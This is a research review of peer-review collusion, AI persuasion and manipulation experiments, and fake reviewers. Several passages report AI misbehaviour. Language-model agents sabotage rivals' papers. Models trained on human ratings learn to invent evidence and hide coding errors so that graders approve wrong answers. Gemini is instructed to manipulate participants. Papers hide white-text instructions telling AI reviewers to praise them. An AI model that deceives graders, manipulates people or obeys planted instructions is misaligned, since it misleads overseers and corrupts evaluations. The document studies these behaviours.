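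When ring members colluded on their bids, about 62% to 64% of their intended pairings became assignments, compared with 18% to 23% when they bid honestly. The share of target papers assigned to at least one ally rose from 28% to 30% under honest bidding to 72% to 77% under collusion. A grant rate of 30% looks modest by comparison.

However, the design favours bids, because the software ranked reviewers by similarity plus twice the value of the bid. Similarity is at most 1, while the strongest bid added 4 and the next strongest 2, so the strongest bid almost always beat any weaker one. A conference that gave bids less weight would grant fewer of them.

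In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) point out that the grant rate also depends on how many other reviewers bid. A bid would carry no advantage if every suitable reviewer bid on every paper in their area. Their simulation assumes that 40% of reviewers place no bids, which makes a colluder's bid count for more. According to Li and colleagues, Xing and Brian also found that an individual doesn't benefit from colluding with a stranger through bids only once. This suggests lasting rings are the greater danger, although AAAI's report shows that at least some reviewers may be tempted by one-off collusion anyway.

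Collusion mainly harms individual authors. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, allies assigned to review the target papers scored them about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did, as instructed. This raised those papers' average scores by almost 0.9. The 30 papers with the highest average scores still included 22 or 23 of the 30 that an independent grader had rated best, the same as without collusion. Li and colleagues similarly found that small rings barely changed the total quality of accepted papers, but a ring of 50 in a field of 100 reduced it by 14.8%.

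### What the calibration secures

Li and colleagues tuned the honest version of their model to public figures from NeurIPS and ICLR before they introduced any cheating. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a second committee judged some of the papers and reached a different decision on 23% of them, compared with 27% in the model. About half of the list of accepted papers differed between the two committees, compared with 48% in the model.

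The amount of luck in honest reviewing determines how many papers sit near the cutoff, where one friendly score can change the result, so this match lends some support to the flip rate of 31%. It does not test the assumptions about colluders. No public statistics show how many rings exist, how large they are or how often their bids succeed, so the modellers chose these values, as they did the 1% chance that an audit catches a dishonest review.

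The two proofs hold for any conference that draws reviewers at random or grants each ally's bid independently at a fixed rate, whatever the calibration. Percentages such as 71.0% depend on both the assumptions and the calibration, so they are best used to compare rules, not to estimate how much collusion occurs at any real conference.

### Language models as reviewers

In a separate test, Li and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash, make the decisions. Fifty agents, including two rings of five, played ten rounds of a conference game. The prompts gave the rules, payoffs and allowed moves, including sabotage, which meant scoring a rival's paper two levels below the honest score.

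With a fixed limit on submissions, DeepSeek agents in a ring sabotaged outsiders at 75% of opportunities, compared with 12% for other reviewers. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 13%. The payoffs explain some of this difference. Pushing out a rival's paper frees a place that any of the ring's papers might take, so a member who cares about the whole ring gains more from each act of sabotage than a lone reviewer would, at the same risk.

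Even when the prompt told ring members to count only their own papers, they sabotaged more than others (39% against 12% for DeepSeek, and 26% against 15% for Qwen). A simulated reviewer that only maximised its own payoff showed no such difference.

These results describe how two language models responded to one set of prompts, and they are poor evidence about people. Simulated authors played by Qwen fabricated results in more than half of their papers, and those played by DeepSeek did so in under 1%. The main model uses a rate of 3.3%, set to match surveys of scientists.

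Sabotage lowered the total value of accepted papers by about 7% in the main simulation, but in DeepSeek's games the total was about 8% higher with sabotage than with honest reviewing, possibly because DeepSeek's simulated authors submitted more often. The ring effect could matter where reviewers let a chatbot pick the score, though they would rarely tell it that it belongs to an alliance.

### Randomised assignment and limits on bids

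A conference can randomise assignments so that no reviewer is certain to get a particular paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that lets organisers cap the probability of assigning each reviewer to each paper. The algorithm finds the probabilities that maximise expected similarity between reviewers and papers within those caps, then draws an assignment with those probabilities. The caps hold however a reviewer has manipulated bids, keywords or text.

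On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, capping the probability of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity between reviewers and papers. A colluder who could previously count on getting an ally's paper would then get it at most half the time. Because two colluders could outvote the honest reviewer on a three-reviewer paper, the assignment algorithm could also keep reviewers with close ties, such as colleagues at one institution, off the same paper, with no further loss of similarity.

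*A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) addresses randomisation for large conferences. Hsieh and colleagues report that randomised assignment reduced the quality of matches very little in laboratory tests and several real deployments.

A cap of 50% helps against one dishonest pair and much less against a large ring. Eight allies who each reached the cap would fill all four seats on average. Li and colleagues calculate how low the grant rate must be to keep the chance of drawing an ally below x:

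π ≤ 1 − (1 − x)^(1/m)

To keep the chance at 10%, the conference can grant at most 2.60% of allies' bids if the ring has five members, and 0.55% if it has 20. One suggested way to enforce the limit is to use caps like those of Jecmen and colleagues.

If the cap covered every pair, a 0.55% limit would force organisers to draw each paper's four reviewers from a pool of more than 700, most of whom would know little about its subject. Even a 2.60% limit would require a pool of more than 150. Jecmen and colleagues' method allows lower caps for suspicious pairs alone, but organisers would have to know which pairs to suspect. Li and colleagues leave the drawbacks of restricting bids to future work.

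AAAI responded in 2026 by forbidding assignments in which two reviewers judge each other's papers and auditing the remaining cases. The penalties for confirmed violations were desk rejection (refusal without review) or bans of several years. The pairing rule still allows a longer loop, in which each of three people reviews the next one's paper. Assignments without short loops are hard to compute, though researchers have found them in practice.

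### Trimmed averages and extra reviewers

Organisers can also limit the effect of a dishonest score after assigning reviewers, by using a trimmed average, which ignores the highest and lowest scores. Suppose three honest reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 6 and an ally gives it 10. Trimming lowers the average from 6 to 5.5. But if a second ally replaces the reviewer who gave 6 and also gives 10, trimming makes things worse by raising the average from 7 to 7.5.

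In Li and colleagues' simulations, trimming removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50. Trimming takes no extra resources, but with four reviewers it discards half of the scores, which can include the score of an honest expert who saw a flaw that the others missed.

Collusion also succeeds more often when reviewers are scarce. With bidding in place, cutting the number of reviewers per paper from four to two raised the share of papers that a ring of five won through collusion from 30% to 46%. Adding reviewers did not help in the simulations when sabotage was present.

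### Detecting a ring

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify colluders, which preventive rules don't do. The researchers remove a suspected group's reviews, recompute which papers the conference would accept, and count how many of the group's own papers are no longer accepted. They adapt this idea from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each bidder according to how much their presence changes the outcome for others.

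Suppose a conference accepts 859 papers, as ICLR did in 2021, and 15 of them are by the suspected group. If only six of the 15 would be accepted without the group's reviews, the group's score is 9/859, or about one percentage point. The software repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flags the suspected group if at most one random group scores as high. Two other measures are how far the group's reviews lower outsiders' scores and how much reviewers disagree about the group's papers.

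Organisers rarely know whom to suspect, so the researchers sort reviewers into clusters by research interests and institution, then add or remove people one at a time to find the most suspicious group. In tests on ICLR 2021 data with one aggressive ring inserted, they produced a broad list and a strict one. The broad list included about 80% of the ring, but only about 55% of the people on it were colluders. When the ring was large, more than 90% of the people on the strict list were colluders, but it included only about 20% of the ring.

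The results are worse for small rings. The broad list includes about 150 people even when the ring is small, so with a ring of 20, at least 130 would be innocent. The broad list reliably reached statistical significance only for rings of about 30 or more, and the strict list needed rings of about 120. The full search takes about a day and a half, which is practical after the reviews are in. A match on the broad list would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

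The test data also make detection look easier than it would be in practice. ICLR doesn't publish who reviewed which paper, so the researchers assigned identities to reviewers at random and inserted the colluding scores themselves. Random identities remove the honest pattern most likely to cause a false alarm, in which members of a small field admire and review each other's work.

Zhou and colleagues had trouble detecting rings from bids alone. One method caught 15 of the 18 colluders but flagged 97 of the 140 reviewers. Another used only the strongest bids and flagged about four people, about three of them colluders, but missed the rest of the ring.

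### Rules about who may review

Conferences have recently tied the right to submit papers to the duty to review them, mainly because submissions have outgrown the supply of qualified reviewers. At ICLR 2027, each person may be an author on at most 20 submissions, and at most one of these may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have published at a major conference in AI or a related field. ICLR says that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no such author. It rejected a quarter of these before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR partly blames AI tools, because they let people produce plausible papers that they can't check themselves.

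ICML, another major AI conference, required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each 2026 submission, and it may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job. These rules target workload and low-quality papers, but they could also hinder a collusion ring, because a newly invented reviewer has no publications. An impostor can still use a real scientist's record, so verifying reviewers' identities requires other tools.

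Li and colleagues simulated a rule like ICLR's, which lets only people with accepted papers review. They found that it can favour established researchers, because only reviewers can sabotage competitors. Without cheating, agents who started out eligible to review averaged 0.285 acceptances per round, and those who did not averaged 0.282. With sabotage, the averages were 0.316 and 0.287. When both sabotage and collusion were possible and eligibility lasted five rounds, members of collusion rings were also more likely than others to stay eligible (77% against 63%).

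The effect on newcomers depends on how long eligibility lasts. In a growing conference where an accepted paper kept someone eligible for 24 rounds, established researchers' acceptance rate exceeded newcomers' by 0.5 percentage points when everyone was honest, and by 3.2 points when sabotage and collusion were possible. The extra advantage from cheating shrank as the conference grew, but did not disappear.

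The model probably overstates the barrier because it treats each paper as the work of one agent. At ICLR, a newcomer with a qualified co-author is exempt from the one-paper limit. ICLR acknowledges that this exemption could lead qualified researchers to offer their names to papers they did not work on. A ring could trade these "gift authorships" as well as favourable reviews. ICLR is watching for them and asks researchers to report any offers.

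ICLR also expects the limits to hurt some honest authors, such as researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* relaxed a rule that reviewers must have published three papers at its main venues, after similar feedback that the rule was too strict. It kept some requirement for earlier work in the field, because reviewers from elsewhere may apply the standards of a different community.

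## Experiments on whether AI-written content changes how people judge

Rules about who may vote or review don't protect against genuine participants who judge on the basis of false beliefs. In experiments, chatbots have shifted political attitudes more than champion debaters did. People grading AI answers have also accepted more wrong ones after researchers trained the AI on human ratings. The evidence is more mixed on how much AI-written content changes what people do.

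Researchers have measured changes in participants' attitudes (such as support for a policy), changes in their actions (such as signing a petition), and wrong verdicts on questions with known answers. A wrong verdict shows directly that someone misjudged, whereas a person may change an attitude because they learned something true.

### Attitudes after a conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat with a randomly assigned AI or person who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.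 A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
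| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure comes from a slightly different calculation, in which AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points instead of 4.6.

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for performing well against the AI. Forty-three of them received coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance.

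AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more.

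False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had made things up. The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so this finding is weaker than the comparison between AI and people. It still matters for voting systems because it suggests that people would not reliably screen out misleading content themselves.

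Every group of human persuaders shifted opinions, so AI was not necessary for that. AI made persuasion stronger and would make it much easier to repeat thousands of times. The experiment may overstate AI's advantage over a well-equipped human campaign, because the chat software blocked copying and pasting. Without that restriction, a campaigner with prepared text could send long messages too.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. How much this decay protects a voting system depends on when people vote. The larger effects are more relevant to someone who rates a post minutes after reading a misleading thread, and the smaller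 ones to someone who answers a public consultation months later.

Real platforms also rarely hold anyone's attention for 14 minutes. The researchers paid online survey takers to have the conversation with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more.

### From attitudes to actions

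In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI used a different strategy than in the policy conversations, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect from either.

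Donating a few pence is a real action that takes little commitment, like voting on most platforms, so it resembles a click on a leaderboard more closely than a change in an attitude score does. However, the charity was popular, having raised over £800,000 through the same firm, so the AI was not asking people to act against their inclinations.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of actions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, whereas rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can examine.

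Participants gave their initial view and then received one-sided information in one of three ways. Some read cards with prepared arguments, while others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in one version of the chat and not to deceive in the other. Afterwards, participants could act on their final view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They learned only at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were invented.

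The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers only participants who initially opposed the view that the cards or the model promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
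| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversation changed beliefs more than it changed actions. On policy, talking to the AI raised the share who changed sides by 14 to 18 percentage points over the cards, but raised the share who signed a petition by only 5 to 7. The difference in donations could be due to chance. In the investment task, AI clearly changed both what participants believed and what they did with their money. In the health task, the AI that was given only a goal did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety rules on health made it less engaging, and that the cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually convincing.

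These gains are relative to one-sided cards, so they show how much more a conversation achieves than a short persuasive text. They don't show how much either changes people's judgments compared with seeing nothing. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, so a global platform can't assume that results from one country apply to all its users.

### How often a model manipulates and whether it succeeds

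Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. A second language model looked for eight of them, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the first model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The two versions still changed almost the same share of minds (49% and 46%) and won almost the same share of petition signatures, and neither difference was statistically significant.

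Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations with more of them showed less change in belief. Conversations that blamed an outside group, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, showed more. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The count of tactics is also approximate, because the automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

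Across all three subjects, the two versions of the AI differed significantly on three of twelve outcomes, and the version told to manipulate had the larger effect each time. All three outcomes were in investment or health, where the researchers did not count the manipulative tactics, so manipulation may make an AI more persuasive in some settings. The policy results still count against filtering out manipulative language as a way for platforms to stop persuaded votes, because the AI that used far less of it persuaded nearly as many people.

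### Graders who approve wrong answers

Researchers cannot tell whether a participant who changed sides on a policy ended up with the wrong view, but they can tell whether someone graded an answer wrongly if the answer is either right or wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), studies people grading answers of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. If raters miss certain kinds of error, the chatbot can learn to make those errors.

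To test this, the researchers trained small language models with the standard method and without any instruction to mislead. The models did two tasks: answering two-choice questions about a long text, with an argument for each answer, and writing short programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two sources of ratings, one of which was votes from Chatbot Arena. Paid graders then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

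| Task and source of ratings | Graders' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that graders accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, graders approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, graders were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions after training, worse than chance. The last column compares the models only on questions both got wrong, so it does not reflect a change in which questions the model could answer.

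The graders worked at least as hard after the model's training as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training. The model's wrong answers changed instead. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the text and stopped contradicting itself. Its faulty programs passed the simple tests that graders usually try, and were harder to read.

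Models trained on actual correctness instead of ratings misled graders far less often, which points to the flawed ratings as the cause. The result also bears on leaderboards, because Arena votes were among the ratings that taught a model to mislead. Wen and colleagues did not enter the model trained on those votes on Arena to test whether it would rise in the ranking. The graders in this experiment cast persuaded votes, although there was no attacker, fake account or intent to deceive.

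The models were small even by 2024 standards, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Today's leading models get far more such questions right, so there are fewer wrong answers for people to approve. But training a model on human approval still rewards hiding the errors that remain, which are likely to be hard for people to spot.

### Length, formatting and tone on leaderboards

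Visitors to Arena have less time than Wen's graders and often cannot check an answer. Wen and colleagues estimate that a vote there may take as little as a minute, and they cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. They also cite a study in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write long answers of lower quality. A developer can therefore win votes without fake voters, by changing how the model being judged writes without changing what it knows.

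Llama 4 caused a dispute in April 2025 because the version that took second place on LMArena was an experimental, tuned version, not the one Meta released to the public. When LMArena later ranked the released version, it placed far lower. Meta had said in its announcement that the entry was experimental, but LMArena said this fell short of what it expected from companies.

Many voters may simply have liked a chattier model, and a preference ranking should reflect that. The people most clearly misled were readers of the ranking, who could reasonably have assumed that the second-placed model was the one they could download.

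A statistical correction can separate some of the effect of style from the rest. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Arena already does for the habit of favouring the answer on the left:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γx))

Here a and b are the models' scores, x measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and γ is how strongly voters prefer that style. LMArena calls its version "style control" and uses answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages.

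Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A writes the longer answer in 80% of their contests and wins 62.5% of those. In the other 20%, both answers are equally long and each model wins half the time. A wins 60% of all the votes, so the ordinary formula gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which is about 70 points on Arena's scale. With the style term added, the formula gives the two models equal scores, because each wins half the contests between equally long answers. It attributes A's extra wins to length, with γx at ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.511, in the contests where A's answer is longer.

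The correction assumes that style and content are separate. But a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful that the shorter one leaves out. The formula can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so it may unfairly lower the score of a thorough model. It also corrects only for features that someone has thought to count, and flattery and false confidence are harder to count than headings. A developer who knows which features the operator measures can focus on the others.

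### Fake majorities

Seeing other people's votes can also sway a judgement, and Schroeder and colleagues base much of their warning about synthetic consensus on this effect. There is good experimental evidence for it, though not from studies of AI. Usman and Williamson cite two experiments with people. In one, Salganik and colleagues (2006) set up a music website where some visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular among these visitors than among those who couldn't see the counts, and which songs succeeded was harder to predict.

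The other experiment, by Muchnik and colleagues (2013), closely resembles vote rigging. The researchers gave randomly chosen new comments on a real news site a single positive vote. This made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. A single negative vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

This matters more when a system shows people earlier votes or submissions. An Arena visitor usually judges a pair of answers that nobody else has seen, so there is no running total to follow. Comment threads with visible scores are more vulnerable, and so are public consultations where people can read earlier submissions.

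*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, by Usman and Williamson (2026), tests whether several sources persuade better than one when the audience sees the same number of messages. In each trial, twelve language-model agents with invented personalities debated a platform policy question over six rounds, writing short posts and voting on each other's. From the second round on, each agent in the attack trials saw five posts per round, one of them from the attacker. The attacker used either one account or four, but the agents saw a total of 60 attacking posts per trial either way.

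On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), four accounts moved the agents 0.057 more than one account did in the main group of four models, and 0.040 less in a group of three larger models. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Even the top of the uncertainty range for the main group, 0.125, is about 2% of the scale, so any advantage from using more accounts in this simulation was at most slight.

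The question remains open for people. Usman and Williamson say their figures predict nothing about human users, who have emotions, long-term relationships and sources of information outside the platform. The design also leaves out much of what makes a fake majority convincing. Each agent saw one hostile post among four ordinary ones, so the attackers never looked like a majority. They also cast no votes, so they could not make their posts seem popular, the tactic that worked in the news site experiment.

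Holding exposure equal is the right way to isolate the effect of the number of accounts, but real attackers use many accounts partly to be seen more often. A version with human participants would need to show some of them several apparently independent accounts that agree, and show others the same arguments from one account. The messages would not need to be written by AI, although AI would make it easier to give each account its own writing style.

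### A second adviser who argues the other side

The most thoroughly tested remedy for misleading AI content is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer. Researchers assign that answer at random, so it is wrong about half the time.

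In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, discussed them over three rounds with either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single copy acting as an adviser, and then judged them again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

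That small change combines two large ones, one with an honest adviser and the other with a misleading adviser. The published results separate the sessions by whether the adviser was right and whether the participant initially agreed with it. Combining these groups shows the change for each kind of adviser.

| What participants heard | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
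| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers on opposite sides | 448 | 63% | 70% |

A misleading AI adviser overturned about half of the correct judgements it argued against. This is the relevant result for someone who wants to corrupt a vote, and it is among the clearest measurements of an AI changing people's votes on questions with known answers. People do worse with debate than with a single adviser that happens to be right, but much better than with one that is wrong. Since users usually can't tell which kind of adviser they have, debate looks like an attractive compromise.

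The benefit was less certain for the sceptical participants. They were about five points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but that difference could be due to chance. Each participant judged many claims, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than judgements by 896 different people would.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each of 507 people a single case to judge. The cases concerned scientific and technical developments that few people know well, and the researchers aimed for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

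That gain may overstate how much the debate helped, because judges in the debate group started almost nine points below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by that much. The group with one adviser started at about 50%, so it could not have gained accuracy this way. After the debate, judges scored only about eight points above guessing. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

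The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review also gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see, and short debates without full access to the information did not help. When the debaters had no information advantage over the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting people answer alone. Training debaters to win adds a further risk, since in one 2026 study the models learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

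Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model doesn't reliably work. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A platform that automated the verdict to save its volunteers' time would lose much of the benefit found with people.

Debate would suit decisions that already take time, such as peer review, better than quick votes. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, far longer than a vote on Arena or a rating on Community Notes. A conference could give reviewers arguments for and against a paper, but the organisers would have to provide both sides, because an attacker who controls both debaters can have one of them argue badly.

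### Warnings, expertise, time and pooled votes

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated, the simplest remedy, did not reduce their persuasive effect. This result may not extend to warnings that a specific claim is false, such as those Community Notes tries to provide, because they give readers information about the claim rather than about who wrote the message.

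When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of AI messages, the AI's influence fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%. The limited AI still shifted attitudes by almost ten points, as much as the best human persuaders did. A platform could impose such limits on accounts it knows are automated, but not on software that posts through accounts it believes are human. Rate limits on all accounts would also cover that software.

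Relevant experience or knowledge gives people limited protection. Wen and colleagues' graders of reading questions were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and their programming graders were students experienced in Python, who could run the code. They still accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. The graders knew the type of task but were not specialists in the subject, so the result is weak evidence about, for example, how well a biologist would review a biology paper. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

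Time to check probably matters more, although none of these experiments varied it. The texts in Wen and colleagues' reading task were about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but graders had three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so the questions were answerable. If a website asks voters to spend more time, it will get fewer votes. An operator could instead ask for careful judgements on a small random sample and use them to measure how often quick votes are wrong.

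Pooling judgements may help as well. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three to seven judges and tried several ways of combining their answers after a debate. Weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This gain was slightly larger than for single judges, but the groups started from different levels, so it is unclear how much the voting itself added. Pooling also assumes that the judges are real and independent, and a few sockpuppets in a panel of seven could decide the result.

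Software that inspects a model's internal workings has done worst at detecting errors that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it. Operators of voting systems would also rarely have the access to a company's model that such methods need, so they have to rely on judges who have enough time and hear the opposing case.

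## Documented cases of fake reviewers, comments and supporters

Investigators have confirmed that people used false identities to review scientific papers and to comment on regulations, mostly without AI. The organisers of two recent Californian campaigns used software whose makers advertise its AI features, but the software company denies that AI was involved in one case, and the campaign group denies it in the other. AI certainly wrote the messages in a few other cases, most of them tests by researchers. Hardly anyone has shown that a deception changed the decision it targeted.

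### Scientists who reviewed their own papers

Journals encountered fake reviewers a decade before chatbots could write a review. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers. Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean researcher, suggested names with email addresses that went to him or his colleagues. An editor became suspicious because the reviews arrived within 24 hours. Moon admitted the scheme in 2012, and a publisher retracted 28 of his papers. Ferguson, Marcus and Oransky (2014), in *The Peer-Review Scam*, counted more than 110 retractions in two years from at least six such schemes.

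The 94 false profiles at OpenReview are a version of the same trick, adapted to conferences that choose their own reviewers. Staff found them in two rounds of investigation, from February to April 2024 and in April 2025, which covered several AI conferences. According to Shah and colleagues, the organisers checked the publication record behind each profile, but the record was genuine and belonged to the scientist being impersonated. Some people created several profiles to improve their chances of being assigned their own paper. Others reviewed a partner's paper in return for the partner reviewing theirs.

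Some of the 94 had signed up as meta-reviewers, who weigh the reviewers' reports and recommend a decision. A fake meta-reviewer could do more damage than a fake reviewer, whose score is one of several.

OpenReview sent a verification link to each of the 94 addresses, and someone clicked every one. Clicking the link showed only that the person could open the mailbox. Two of the addresses used the ".edu" domains of institutions that no longer exist.

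The report's four authors all work for OpenReview or sit on its board. They had access to account records that outsiders lack, but nobody independent has checked the cases. Shah and colleagues don't say what first raised suspicion, perhaps deliberately, or whether any conference accepted an impostor's paper, so it is unknown whether the scheme changed any decisions. They also know of no similar investigation on any other platform, although many conferences and journals recruit through the same kind of open form.

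### Reviews written by AI

AI has entered peer review mainly through genuine reviewers who let a chatbot do the work. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, attribute this partly to weak incentives, since a careful review takes a long time and brings little reward. They add that organisers find such reviews hard to spot because nobody can verify a judgement about novelty or importance when the conference makes its decision, so a shallow review looks much like an honest difference of opinion.

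Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, compared the wording of peer reviews with samples known to come from people or from AI. They estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted shortly before the deadline. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated.

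These figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a share of text and the later one a share of reviews. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result. A detector can recognise a chatbot's prose but can't determine who formed the opinion. It might flag a reviewer who read the paper closely and had a chatbot turn rough notes into paragraphs, but it would miss one who restated a chatbot's verdict in their own words.

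Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted reviews affect decisions. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had received such a review. The comparison is observational, although the researchers matched similar papers.

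### Instructions hidden in papers

When reviewers use chatbots to assess papers, authors can hide instructions to the chatbot in the text. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported on 17 manuscripts, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained concealed instructions for an AI to review the paper favourably. The instructions were in white text or tiny type, which a human reader would miss but software would read. One author, at the South Korean university KAIST, called this inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI when they shouldn't.

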